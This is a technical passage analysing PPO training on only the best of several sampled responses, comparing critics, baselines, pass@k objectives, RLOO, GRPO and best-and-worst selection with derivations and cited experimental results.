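Zhang and colleagues tested the closest documented recipe to winner-only PPO. Their method ranks the responses to each prompt and assigns each rank a probability of entering the update. In the best-only variant, the top response has a probability of 1 and the others 0. Their general description of the method uses five responses per prompt, not four, which makes selection only slightly stricter. The expected gain rises from 1.03 to 1.16 standard deviations, and the chance that the selected response beats a fresh one rises from 80% to 83%.

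The researchers started from a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that they had fine-tuned on programming problems. They then ran PPO on 3,000 prompts for two of the benchmarks and 1,000 for the third. The learning rate was $5\times10^{-7}$ for the actor and $9\times10^{-6}$ for the critic, 18 times as high. They normalised rewards and advantages, went through the prompts five times, averaged about three updates per response, and kept the best checkpoint. PPO treated the selected responses as ordinary output of the actor, without correcting for the selection.

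Zhang and colleagues also tried keeping every response whose score exceeded a threshold, which they tuned on separate validation data. This variant did better than ordinary PPO on one of two programming benchmarks and worse on the other.

Many papers use both best-of-n and PPO without combining them. Coste and colleagues compare them as two separate ways of optimising against a reward model. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) used the same reward model to choose the best of ten responses at deployment and, separately, to train a model with PPO. PPO can also generate four responses per prompt without selecting among them. In one of Ivison and colleagues' runs, all four entered the update.

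A filter can also remove responses for reasons other than their scores. *EasyPPO* tested one that kept responses cut off by the length limit out of both the actor's and the critic's updates. The reward of the remaining responses rose, but the share of responses that hit the limit approached 100%, because the actor was no longer penalised for failing to finish. A filter can therefore change what PPO optimises, even when the responses it removes look like noise.

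Selection is better documented for methods without a critic. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, covers the choice of responses for the update as a separate topic. One of its examples, Group Filtered Policy Optimization, keeps the responses that do best on a chosen measure, such as brevity, and sets the advantages of the others to zero. Xu and colleagues ran an experiment that generated 64 responses per prompt and trained on 16. Keeping the highest-scoring responses did worse than keeping responses with widely spread rewards. They limit their claims to GRPO and note that PPO would need separate experiments.

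GRPO cannot train on only the best response if its baseline is the average reward of the responses kept after selection. With one response kept, that average is the response's own reward, so the advantage is always zero. PPO avoids this problem because its baseline comes from the critic.

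## What PPO learns when only the best response is used

PPO's critic lets it train on a single selected response, but that response is still not typical of the actor. Suppose an actor opens its answers cautiously half the time and boldly half the time. A cautious opening always leads to a score of 0.5, while a bold one leads to 2 or −2 with equal probability, an average of 0. Ordinary PPO makes the cautious opening more likely because its average score is higher.

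Best-of-four selection picks a successful bold answer whenever the four responses include one, which happens 68% of the time. It picks a cautious answer 31% of the time and a failed bold answer only 0.4% of the time. Failed bold answers almost disappear from the training data, and PPO trained only on the selected responses makes the bold opening more likely.

Learning to be bold is appropriate if the deployed system will also generate four responses and show the best one. An actor that is always bold then has an expected best score of 1.75, compared with 0.5 for one that is always cautious. If users see only one response, the actor should learn to be cautious instead, because a bold response scores 0 on average and a cautious one scores 0.5.

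### Why the probability ratio does not correct for selection

If a response scores higher than a fraction $F$ of the actor's responses, selecting the best of four makes it $4F^3$ times as likely as it is under the actor. The policy gradient requires an average over the actor's own responses, so a program would have to divide each selected response's contribution by $4F^3$ to recover that average.

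Both log-probabilities in PPO's probability ratio leave out the selection step, so the ratio doesn't correct for it. On the first gradient step, when every ratio equals one, PPO treats the best response as if it were the only one the actor had generated.

Adding the missing factor would make the average update the same as in ordinary PPO. Individual updates would be much noisier, because a winner at the 50th percentile of the actor's responses would get a weight of 2 and one at the 10th percentile would get a weight of 250. Selection is therefore useful only if the developer wants a different objective from ordinary PPO's.

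The KL penalty has the same problem, because the program estimates it only from selected responses. Relative to ordinary PPO, the penalty's weight is 0.4% as large on a response scoring at the 10th percentile and 3.9 times as large on one at the 99th. If an update makes strange, low-scoring responses more likely, the penalty does little to correct this, because those responses are rarely selected. They do appear among the other three responses, which is another reason to measure drift on all four.

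### What the critic learns

The effect of selection also depends on which responses the critic trains on. If the program discards the other three responses before training, the critic learns to predict the expected reward of the best of four. If the critic trains on all four and only the actor's update is restricted to the best one, the critic learns to predict the actor's average reward.

In the running example, the four scores were 0.2, 0.9, 1.4 and −0.3. Their average is 0.55 and their standard deviation is about 0.75, so if scores are normally distributed, the expected best of four is about 1.32. The winner's advantage is 0.85 with a critic that predicts the average and 0.08 with one that predicts the best of four. If the winner had scored 1.0, the second critic would have given it an advantage of −0.32, and PPO would have made it less likely even though its score was well above the actor's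 average.

Writing $V_4$ for the expected best of four and $b$ for the critic's prediction, the average update splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{sel}}\big[(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{sel}}\big[(r-V_4)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]+(V_4-b)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{sel}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

The averages are over the selected responses. The last term is the supervised fine-tuning update on these responses, multiplied by $V_4-b$. If the critic predicts the average score of the best of four, this term is zero. If it predicts the average score of all responses, $V_4-b$ is 1.03 standard deviations of the score, and PPO largely imitates the selected responses. About 94% of them then have positive advantages, compared with 48% when the critic predicts the best-of-four average.

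A critic warmed up on ordinary responses learns to predict their average reward, so early updates resemble imitation of the best responses. If the critic then trains only on the best of four, its predictions rise towards the rewards of those responses and the advantages shrink. A developer might conclude that the actor has stopped improving, when the advantages have shrunk only because the critic's predictions have risen.

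Whitening makes the choice between the two critics matter less. Subtracting the batch's mean advantage removes most of the imitation term if $V_4$ exceeds the average by about the same amount on every prompt. Some of the term remains on prompts whose scores vary more than usual, and on the early tokens of a response. Near the end of a response, the score is almost determined, so both critics predict nearly the same value.

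A critic trained only on winners also has survivorship bias in its predictions partway through a response. In the example of the two openings, almost all the bold openings in its training data succeeded, so it learns to predict 1.98 after a bold opening, although the actor's true average at that point is 0. When $\lambda$ is well below 1, the advantage of the opening depends heavily on this prediction, which makes the bold opening look even better.

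### Which responses gain

The choice of critic changes which responses gain probability. The entries in the next table were calculated, not measured in an experiment, assuming that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and that the actor can adjust each response's probability independently. Each entry is a response's average weight in the update minus the average weight over all of the actor's responses, so the update favours responses with positive entries.

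| Response's percentile | Ordinary PPO | Exact max@4 update | Winner-only, critic predicts best of four | Winner-only, critic predicts average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | −1.28 | −0.73 | −0.01 | −1.03 |
| 50th | 0 | −0.57 | −0.51 | −1.03 |
| 70th | 0.52 | −0.09 | −0.69 | −0.31 |
| 90th | 1.28 | 1.55 | 0.74 | 2.71 |
| 99th | 2.33 | 5.23 | 5.03 | 8.00 |

When PPO trains only on the best of four responses and the critic predicts that best score, it discourages a response at the 70th percentile much more than one at the 10th. The response at the 10th percentile is almost never the best of its four, so PPO rarely trains on it. The one at the 70th is sometimes the best, when the other three score lower, but it falls short of the critic's prediction, so PPO lowers its probability. Ordinary PPO and an exact max@4 update don't have this flaw, because both favour a response more the higher it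 scores.

### Right-or-wrong rewards

When each response is either right or wrong, the objective can be worked out exactly. The derivation below assumes no clipping, KL penalty or whitening, and a critic whose predictions are exact.

Let $p$ be the probability that one response to a prompt is correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The probability that at least one of four is correct is $P=1-(1-p)^4$, which is also the probability that the winner is correct. The gradient of the log-probability averages $\nabla p/p$ over the actor's correct responses and $-\nabla p/(1-p)$ over its wrong ones. With a baseline $b$, the average update is therefore

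$$\left[\frac{P(1-b)}{p}+\frac{(1-P)\,b}{1-p}\right]\nabla p$$

If the critic is trained on winners, $b=P$ and the bracket reduces to $(P/p)(1-p)^3$. If it is trained on all four responses, $b=p$ and the bracket becomes $P(1-p)/p+p(1-p)^3$. For comparison, the exact gradient of max@4 is $\nabla P=4(1-p)^3\,\nabla p$, and ordinary PPO gives $\nabla p$.

| Success probability p | Ordinary PPO | Exact max@4 update | Winner-only, baseline P | Winner-only, baseline p |
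|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 3.43 | 3.18 | 3.57 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1.37 | 0.87 | 1.88 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.032 | 0.010 | 0.256 |

Every multiplier is positive, so each method pushes towards correct answers on each prompt taken alone. The methods differ in how much weight they give each prompt. Ordinary PPO gives $\nabla p$ the same weight on a prompt with a 5% success rate as on one with an 80% rate. The max@4 update weights the harder prompt 107 times as heavily as the easier one. For winner-only PPO, the ratio is about 319 with baseline $P$ and 14 with baseline $p$. Once the actor usually succeeds within four attempts, the max@4 and winner-only updates do little to make it more reliable.

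Training on only the best of four responses can make single responses worse, because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. Suppose an update raises the success rate on a hard prompt from 5% to 6% but lowers it on an easy prompt from 80% to 70%. Average accuracy falls from 42.5% to 38%, but the average chance that at least one of four responses succeeds rises from 59.2% to 60.6%.

Researchers call the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts pass@$k$, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Writing $q=1-p$ turns the two winner-only multipliers into sums that match known derivatives:

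$$\text{baseline }P:\;q^3+q^4+q^5+q^6\qquad\qquad\text{baseline }p:\;q+q^2+2q^3$$

The derivative of pass@$j$ with respect to $p$ is $j\,q^{\,j-1}$. The first sum is therefore the gradient of pass@4/4 + pass@5/5 + pass@6/6 + pass@7/7, so training with four responses per prompt in effect optimizes the actor for up to seven attempts. The second sum is the gradient of pass@2/2 + pass@3/3 + pass@4/2. Neither objective includes pass@1, the measure that matters when users see one response.

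### The runner-up as a baseline

A developer who does want the best possible max@4 can compute an unbiased update that also trains only the winner. It differs from winner-only PPO in the weight it gives that response. The derivation starts from the policy gradient for four independent responses with a shared reward:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(r_1,\dots,r_4)\big]=\mathbb{E}\left[\max(r_1,\dots,r_4)\sum_{i=1}^{4}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\right]$$

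This is correct but noisy. In the running example, all four responses would receive a weight of 1.4, including the one that scored −0.3. *RSPO* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) calls this hitchhiking, because a poor response gains from appearing alongside a good one.

Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, give each response its own baseline: the best score among the others. That number doesn't depend on the response being evaluated, so subtracting it leaves the average unchanged. For the three losers, the best of all four and the best of the others are the same score, 1.4, so their weights are zero. For the winner, the best of the others is the runner-up's 0.9, which leaves a weight of 0.5:

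$$\nabla_\theta\,\text{max@4}=\mathbb{E}\big[(r_{\text{best}}-r_{\text{second}})\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{best}}\mid x)\big]$$

A critic compares the winner's score with the score it expects for the prompt, whereas this baseline compares the winner with the other three responses in the group. If the runner-up had scored 1.38, the group would have done almost as well without the winner, and the weight would be 0.02. Both critics would still give the same advantages as before, 0.85 and 0.08. If the winner scored 1.0 and the runner-up 0.2, the weight would be 0.8, but a critic that predicts the best of four would give an advantage of −0.32.

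The lead is never negative, so this update never directly lowers the probability of a response it trains on. The update can also be very sparse, because with right-or-wrong rewards the lead is zero unless exactly one of the four responses is correct. At success rates of 5%, 30% and 80%, exactly one response is correct in 17%, 41% and 2.6% of groups, respectively.

Standard PPO code needs two changes to use this weight. First, whitening must not subtract the mean if the batch contains only winners. With normally distributed scores, the winner's lead over the second-best response averages 0.73 standard deviations, or about 0.55 in the running example. Subtracting that mean would turn a lead of 0.5 into −0.05, and PPO would make that winner less likely.

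Training on only the best response also changes the correction PPO needs for later gradient steps on the same batch, when the actor has already changed. *The Best of N Worlds* (Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) shows that an exact correction requires the product of the probability ratios of all the responses in the group, because the maximum depends on all of them. If each of four whole responses has become 10% more likely, the product is $1.1^4\approx1.46$, whereas PPO's usual ratio for the best response would be 1.1. The paper approximates the product by adding the individual changes to 1, which gives 1.4 here. Taking only one gradient step per batch avoids the problem.

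### Reducing the noise

Generating more than four responses per prompt makes the max@4 update less sparse. *RSPO* gives the same multiplier for right-or-wrong rewards as the calculation above, $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. From $n$ responses, $c$ of them correct, it estimates $(1-p)^{k-1}$ for each correct response as $\binom{n-c}{k-1}/\binom{n-1}{k-1}$, the share of groups of $k-1$ other responses that contain no correct one. With four responses and $k=4$, this is 1 for a lone correct response and 0 otherwise, as under the runner-up rule. With eight responses and two correct ones, both correct responses receive an estimate of 20/35, or 0.57, whereas the runner-up rule applied to all eight would give both 0.

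In tests on mathematical reasoning, Zhang, Gao and colleagues found that their method consistently beat the version with hitchhiking, and that it worked best when the $k$ used in training matched the $k$ used in evaluation. These results support choosing a better estimator when max@$k$ is the goal, but they don't show whether max@$k$ training helps when users see only one response.

The runner-up weight is never negative, so its average is positive, and this constant offset adds noise to the update just as a missing baseline does. In *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) therefore subtract the average weight of the other responses. They compute each of those weights without the response being evaluated to keep the estimate unbiased, which requires at least five responses for max@4.

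If a fifth response in the running example scored 0.6, the winner's advantage would be 0.5 and each of the other four would get −0.125. The winner's advantage is still its lead over the runner-up, but the losers now split a penalty of the same size, so the advantages add up to zero.

In experiments on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, this baseline reduced gradient variance by an average of 77.4% compared with PKPO, an earlier unbiased estimator that lacks it. Across five mathematics benchmarks, it improved pass@256 over PKPO by 2.4% with that model and by 5.2% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. This comparison is also between ways of training for the best of several responses, and the benefit comes from including the other responses in the update again.

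### Experiments against ordinary training

Several studies also compare max@$k$ training with training on the average reward. Tang and colleagues tested the runner-up estimator and a variant that is less noisy but biased. The variant subtracts the group's mean advantage from each response's advantage, which in the running example gives the winner 0.375 and each loser −0.125. For four responses, the variant's objective is three quarters of the expected best score plus one quarter of the expected second-best.

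Results on the MATH dataset were mixed. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and four responses per problem, training for pass@4 gave slightly better pass@4 and slightly worse average accuracy on the training problems, with most of the gain on the harder ones. On the test problems, ordinary training did well at one and four attempts and tended to fall behind only at larger numbers, such as 16 and 64. A 70-billion-parameter model showed no clear benefit on MATH. It already solved about 90% of the training problems within four attempts, so only a few groups produced a lead. The same model did benefit on HARP, a harder set of about 4,300 problems, though only training performance is available for that set.

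The clearest differences came from competitive programming. They trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on about 12,000 problems from CodeContests, with eight responses per problem and a reward of +1 or −1. One set of runs used PPO with a critic. Each response's reward was its contribution to the best score of the group, the critic learned to predict that contribution, and all eight responses entered the update. The CodeContests test results were:

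| PPO objective | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 24.9% | 34.6% | 41.1% |
| Pass@8, runner-up estimator | 21.2% | 41.4% | 51.0% |
| Pass@8, biased variant | 22.6% | 45.1% | 56.3% |

The table's pattern mostly held when the runs without a critic and three other evaluation sets were included. Training for pass@8 raised pass@10 in all 16 comparisons with ordinary training and lowered pass@1 in 12 of them. The four exceptions were all PPO runs, and the largest gain in pass@1 was 1.6 percentage points.

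Smaller updates may explain part of the gain at many attempts. By the end of training, PPO on the average reward had moved the actor much further from the reference model, while the sparse pass@8 updates kept it close. In a toy problem with 100 possible actions, Tang and colleagues likewise found that ordinary updates improved the average fastest, while updates aimed at the best of four gained more per unit of divergence. Smaller updates don't seem to explain the whole gain, though. On MATH, the runner-up estimator gave clearly better pass@$k$ on the training problems than ordinary training did at the same divergence. Ordinary training could still score higher after a fixed number of steps, because it moved away from the reference model faster.

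These PPO runs differ from winner-only PPO in how the critic's baseline affects the update. Subtracting the critic's prediction is harmless when all the responses in a group enter the update, because the baseline's contributions cancel on average. They no longer cancel when only the winner is used.

Bagirov and colleagues included two methods that are closer to winner-only training. Both are versions of GRPO that have no critic and give an advantage only to the highest-scoring responses. One subtracts the group's mean score, and the other subtracts the next-best score. The team trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct for one epoch on 2,490 programming problems, using eight responses per problem and rewarding each response by the share of tests it passed. The table shows the expected score of one response (max@1) and of the best of 128 (max@128). For ordinary training, it includes results with standard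 updates and with three passes over each batch.

| Training | CodeContests, max@1 | CodeContests, max@128 | LiveCodeBench, max@1 | LiveCodeBench, max@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.317 | 0.710 | 0.266 | 0.598 |
| Ordinary reward | 0.397 | 0.688 | 0.339 | 0.586 |
| Ordinary reward, three passes | 0.401 | 0.701 | 0.343 | 0.608 |
| Winner minus group mean | 0.375 | 0.702 | 0.309 | 0.593 |
| Winner minus next-best score | 0.394 | 0.678 | 0.315 | 0.557 |
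| Max@k with corrected ratios | 0.370 | 0.718 | 0.338 | 0.616 |

Both winner-only methods raised the score of a single response above the untrained model's, but by less than ordinary training did. At 128 attempts, subtracting the group mean roughly matched ordinary training, and subtracting the next-best score did worse. With corrected ratios, the best method at 128 attempts uses all eight responses and replaces each response's reward with a weighted sum of the best scores in the groups that contain it.

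The next-best version differs slightly from the exact runner-up estimator. When several responses tie for first place, its formula weights each of them by the gap to the next lower score, whereas the exact estimator would give them zero weight. Ties are likely when the reward is the share of tests passed, so this version's poor results are weaker evidence about the exact estimator than the name "next-best" suggests.

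Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026), in *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives*, also train only the winner and subtract the group's mean score. They break ties at random and use no critic or KL penalty. For right-or-wrong rewards, they prove that the update follows the gradient of pass@2/2 + pass@3/3 + … + pass@$k$/$k$. With four responses, this equals the gradient of the success rate multiplied by $q+q^2+q^3$, where $q$ is the probability that a response is wrong. The multiplier is only $q^3$ less than that of winner-only PPO with a critic that predicts the average score of a single response. Their single-model runs are therefore published results for a method close to that version.

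Those runs used five responses per prompt. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct solved 40.9% of 4×4 Sudoku puzzles with 12 empty cells in one attempt and 74.2% in five. On logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, it solved 56.8% in one attempt and 90.6% in five. Replacing the group mean with the runner-up lowered the five-attempt results to 73.4% on Sudoku and 86.5% on the logic puzzles, but only the drop on the logic puzzles appeared in all three training runs. The group mean works better here because it gives a signal whenever a group contains both right and wrong answers, while the runner-up gives one only when a single answer is right.

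Mahajan and colleagues didn't run ordinary training for comparison, so their results can't show whether training only on the best responses helped. They do show that performance can collapse late in training, as it did in two of the three runs on school mathematics with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In one of them, the five-attempt score fell from 83.9% to 65.4%. The main results use checkpoints from before the collapse.

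The main proposal is to train five sets of added weights and take one response from each. On Sudoku, this raised the five-attempt score to 80.3% but lowered single-attempt accuracy to 34.6%. Each set of weights specialised in some of the puzzles, so the method helps only if the system can then pick the right answer from the five responses.

These studies give little reason to train for the best of several responses if a system shows users only one. The quality of a single answer usually fell compared with ordinary training, including when Zhang, Shen and colleagues trained PPO itself on the best response. All of this evidence comes from mathematics, programming and puzzle tasks with automatic checks, so the results could differ for chat responses scored by a learned reward model.

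### What the losing responses contribute

With a baseline of 0.55, the three discarded responses in the running example would have had advantages of −0.35, 0.35 and −0.85. The last is as large as the winner's but negative, so PPO would have used it to make that particular response less likely. Raising the winner's probability also lowers the probability of everything else, but it doesn't distinguish bad responses from ones the actor has hardly tried.

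Take an actor with three possible responses: a good one at 20%, a bad one at 40% and a third, not yet sampled, at 40%. Each has its own logit. The next table shows how the logits change after an update with an advantage of +1 on the good response, −1 on the bad one, or both:

| Update | Good response | Bad response | Unsampled response |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 on the good response | +0.8 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
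| −1 on the bad response | +0.2 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| Both | +1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |

A positive update on the good response alone lowers the probability of the unsampled response as much as that of the bad one. Adding a negative update on the bad response cancels this side effect on the unsampled response, so the actor can still sample it and training can test whether it is better.

When PPO trains only on the best of four responses, how much it learns from wrong answers depends on the critic. With right-or-wrong rewards and a success rate of 30%, wrong answers account for 30% of the average update in ordinary PPO. In winner-only PPO, their share falls to about 5% if the critic predicts the average reward over all responses. If the critic instead predicts the average reward of the best of four, their share stays at 30%, because the few wrong answers that are selected have much larger negative advantages.

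That second case becomes very noisy on easier prompts. At a success rate of 80%, wrong answers should supply 80% of the update, but all four responses are wrong in only one group in 625. A batch of 64 such prompts has about a 10% chance of containing at least one such group. Most batches therefore push the actor only weakly towards correct answers, and an occasional batch contains one very large correction.

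Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, measured what negative updates do over a whole training run. They generated responses with the final model, then went back to earlier checkpoints and calculated whether the positive and negative parts of each update moved the model towards those responses. In PPO and GRPO, the positive part did, while the negative part partly offset this movement and had no stable target of its own. They consider this consistent with negative updates helping to sustain exploration, since these updates slow the actor's convergence on the answers it already favours.

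Bagirov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues that attributes the loss of variety after reinforcement learning to updates on positive examples. But the model Bagirov and colleagues trained with ordinary GRPO, which also uses negative examples, still became more confident and less varied, so training on the losing responses too doesn't entirely prevent the problem. The loss of variety does more harm to winner-only PPO, because selecting the best response depends on having varied responses to choose from.

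The best strength for negative updates may also change during training. Wang and colleagues developed methods that adjust it by stage, and these beat the corresponding baselines in preference alignment, reasoning and tool use. Winner-only PPO offers no direct control over this strength. The number of clearly bad responses it trains on depends on how often all four responses are bad, which falls rapidly as the actor improves.

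## Training on all four, on the best and worst, or on the best alone

Once the actor has generated four responses and the reward model has scored them, developers can update the actor in several ways besides winner-only PPO. Most of these keep at least one losing response, and some replace the critic with the scores of the other responses. The table shows the weight each method gives to the four responses in the running example, using a critic that predicts their average of 0.55:

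| Method | Baseline | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.3 | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on all four | Critic | +0.85 | +0.35 | −0.35 | −0.85 | Nothing |
| RLOO | Average of the other three | +1.13 | +0.47 | −0.47 | −1.13 | The critic |
| GRPO | Average of all four, then division by their standard deviation | +1.31 | +0.54 | −0.54 | −1.31 | The critic |
| GRPO on the best and worst | Average of the two, then division by their standard deviation | +1 | – | – | −1 | The critic and the two middle responses |
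| Winner-only PPO | Critic | +0.85 | – | – | – | The three losers |
| SFT on the best | None | +1 | – | – | – | The critic, the three losers and the size of the winner's lead |

GRPO divides by the spread of the four scores, 0.65. The 0.75 used earlier is an estimate of the spread of scores across all the responses the actor could give to the prompt.

### PPO on every response

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, ran PPO with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 responses per prompt and trained on every response. The actor was a 9-billion-parameter GLM4 model, and the reward model had either 9 or 32 billion parameters. The number of gradient steps stayed the same across runs, but each step used 128 responses in the one-response runs, 512 in the four-response runs and 2,048 in the sixteen-response runs.

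More responses helped on most tasks, and the largest gains usually came between one and four. These are the scores for four and sixteen, in per cent:

| Training | MATH | GPQA (science) | LiveCodeBench | GSM8K (school maths) | MMLU (general knowledge) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 48.2 | 27.8 | 21.0 | 85.3 | 71.4 | 50.7 |
| 4 responses, 9B reward model | 51.4 | 30.1 | 24.0 | 85.0 | 71.0 | 52.3 |
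| 16 responses, 9B reward model | 52.8 | 31.5 | 24.3 | 85.5 | 71.1 | 53.0 |
| 4 responses, 32B reward model | 53.5 | 32.6 | 24.3 | 86.5 | 70.4 | 53.5 |
| 16 responses, 32B reward model | 53.3 | 33.0 | 25.0 | 87.2 | 69.4 | 53.6 |

Going from four responses to sixteen added 0.7 points to the average with the smaller reward model and 0.1 with the larger one. Switching to the larger reward model at four responses added more, 1.2 points. Results were less favourable outside reasoning tasks. MMLU fell below the SFT model's score in all four rows, and scores on AlignBench, a test of chat quality, dropped significantly at sixteen responses. The smaller reward model also gave better AlignBench results than the larger one.

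Hou and colleagues recommend four or eight responses per prompt as an efficient use of compute for most tasks, but that advice applies to training on all of them. With four responses instead of one, each gradient step averages over four times as much data, which makes it less noisy. Winner-only PPO would generate the same 512 responses but average over only 128, as in the one-response runs, so selecting the best responses would have to compensate for the lost noise reduction.

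The gain from using four responses per prompt instead of one may also come from reward normalisation. Hou and colleagues normalised the rewards for each prompt by subtracting the average score of its responses and dividing by their standard deviation. With a single response, this gives zero divided by zero, so the one-response runs must have handled rewards differently. Normalisation also gives PPO a second baseline, because it makes the average reward for every prompt zero before the critic makes any prediction.

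They did not compare four responses to each of 128 prompts with one response to each of 512 prompts. Both give 512 responses per step, but the second covers more varied prompts. So it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from having several responses to the same prompt and how much from having more data.

Ivison and colleagues also kept the number of gradient steps fixed and found smaller effects. Generating four responses per prompt recovered only half of the 0.6 points they had lost by generating responses in larger batches. Generating two recovered nothing, although training time rose from 12 hours to 16.

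The four-response run also used 256 prompts at a time instead of 512. This reduced the number of updates between rounds of generation from eight to four, so the actor trained on responses from a more recent version of itself. That change could explain the 0.3-point gain just as well as the extra responses could, and a difference this small could also be due to chance.

### Using the other responses as the baseline

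REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) both replace the critic with an average of the group's scores, but they calculate the advantages differently:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}}=r_i-\frac13\sum_{j\neq i}r_j,\qquad A_i^{\text{GRPO}}=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average of the four scores and $s$ is their standard deviation. Every token of a response gets the same advantage.

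RLOO leaves each response's own score out of its baseline, which keeps the average update equal to the ordinary policy gradient. Including that score, as GRPO does, only scales the advantage down, since with four responses $r_i-\bar r$ is always three quarters of the RLOO advantage.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes a bigger difference. Like whitening, it can amplify noise, but GRPO does it separately for each prompt, so a prompt with four nearly equal responses counts as much as one where some responses are clearly better than others.

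A group baseline gives no training signal when all four scores are equal. With right-or-wrong rewards, this happens in 81% of groups when the success rate is 5%, 12.5% when it is 50% and 41% when it is 80%. A critic that predicts a 5% chance of success still gives four wrong answers small negative advantages.

Whether a critic is a better baseline than the group average depends on how accurate the critic is. The average of the other three scores has an error variance one third as large as the variance among responses to the prompt. With the running example's standard deviation of 0.75, the critic's typical error at the start of a response must be below 0.43 points to beat that average. With sixteen responses, it must be below 0.19. A critic can also improve its prediction partway through a response, which a group average cannot do.

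Hou and colleagues found almost no difference between PPO and GRPO in benchmark performance. Using the same five benchmarks, their averages were:

| Setting | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 4 responses, 9B reward model | 52.3% | 52.0% |
| 4 responses, 32B reward model | 53.5% | 53.6% |
| 16 responses, 9B reward model | 53.0% | 53.1% |
| 16 responses, 32B reward model | 53.6% | 53.9% |

PPO's reward rose more steadily during training, while GRPO moved the actor much further from the SFT model and made its responses longer.

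Hou and colleagues multiplied negative rewards by a constant below one to keep GRPO stable. After normalisation, a negative reward means a response scored below its group's average, so the constant weakens the updates that make such responses less likely. A constant of zero would remove those updates, which is close to what winner-only training does.

### Keeping the best and the worst

A program that has to drop some responses can drop the ones that add least to the comparison. Xu and colleagues keep the $m$ responses whose scores have the largest variance. They prove that, for some $k$, the responses with the $k$ highest and $m-k$ lowest scores always form such a subset.

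The proof swaps one response at a time. Suppose the kept scores have an average of $\mu$, and one of them, $r$, is below this average while a lower score $r'$ has been left out. Replacing $r$ with $r'$ changes the average to $\mu'$ and the variance by

$$\frac1m\,(r'-r)\,\big(r'+r-\mu'-\mu\big)$$

Neither factor is positive, so the variance cannot fall. The same argument applies to scores above the average, and repeating the swaps leaves only the highest and lowest scores. A program can therefore sort the scores and compare $m+1$ splits between top and bottom instead of checking every subset. With right-or-wrong rewards, taking half from the top and half from the bottom always maximizes the variance.

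When choosing two of the four responses, the rule keeps the best and the worst, here 1.4 and −0.3. It can't choose a single response, because the variance of one number is always zero.

In the earlier example of cautious and bold openings, winner-only PPO favoured the bold one because it rarely trained on failed bold answers. If the program also keeps the worst response, the update includes a failed bold answer in 68% of groups. With a baseline equal to the average score, the average update then favours the cautious opening, exactly as strongly as if the program had kept two responses at random.

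The next table compares the updates for normally distributed scores, under the same assumptions as the earlier table of percentiles. The entries are calculated, and both selective methods use a critic that predicts the average score:

| Response's percentile | Ordinary PPO | Best and worst | Winner-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | −1.28 | −1.87 | −1.03 |
| 50th | 0 | 0 | −1.03 |
| 70th | 0.52 | 0.39 | −0.31 |
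| 90th | 1.28 | 1.87 | 2.71 |
| 99th | 2.33 | 4.51 | 8.00 |

Training on the best and worst responses gives extra weight to extreme scores but treats high and low scores symmetrically. Training PPO on the best response alone lowers the probability of a median response as much as that of a response at the 10th percentile.

This benefit depends on keeping the size of the scores. Xu and colleagues calculate GRPO's average and standard deviation from the kept responses only. When two responses are kept, their advantages are always +1 and −1, whether the scores are 1.4 and −0.3 or 1.40 and 1.39. In the example of the two openings, the bold one would be best as often as it was worst, so the average update would favour neither.

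Xu and colleagues found that calculating the average and standard deviation from the selected responses worked better than calculating them from the full group. They kept 16 of 64 responses, and the rewards came from automatic checks of the answer and its format. The result may not hold for two responses scored by a learned reward model.

Their main experiments trained models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics and chemistry. Training on selected responses reached 99% of ordinary GRPO's peak accuracy 1.7 to 3.0 times as fast as ordinary GRPO did. The speed-up was 1.8 to 3.0 in the four single-GPU settings, but there ordinary GRPO generated only as many responses as it could train on at once, while the selective method generated two to eight times as many. The speed-up was 1.7 in the two multi-GPU settings, which are a cleaner test of selection because both methods generated 512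 responses per prompt and the selective one trained on 128 of them.

On school mathematics, training on the responses with the most varied scores worked better than training on the highest-scoring ones, a random subset, or responses spaced evenly through the ranking. The poor result for the highest-scoring responses counts against selecting only the best, but they would probably have done better under PPO because of how GRPO calculates its baseline. If at least 16 of 64 responses earn full marks, the 16 highest all have the same reward, and GRPO gives them each an advantage of zero. This happens more often as the model improves. PPO's critic would still give these responses a nonzero advantage, so the experiment doesn't settle how PPO trained only on the best responses would compare.

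### Training on one right and one wrong answer

*BPPO* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) trains on only two responses from each group of 8, 16 or 32. It keeps the shortest correct response and the shortest wrong one, and skips the prompt if the group has no correct response or no wrong one. The method is a version of GRPO, so it has no critic.

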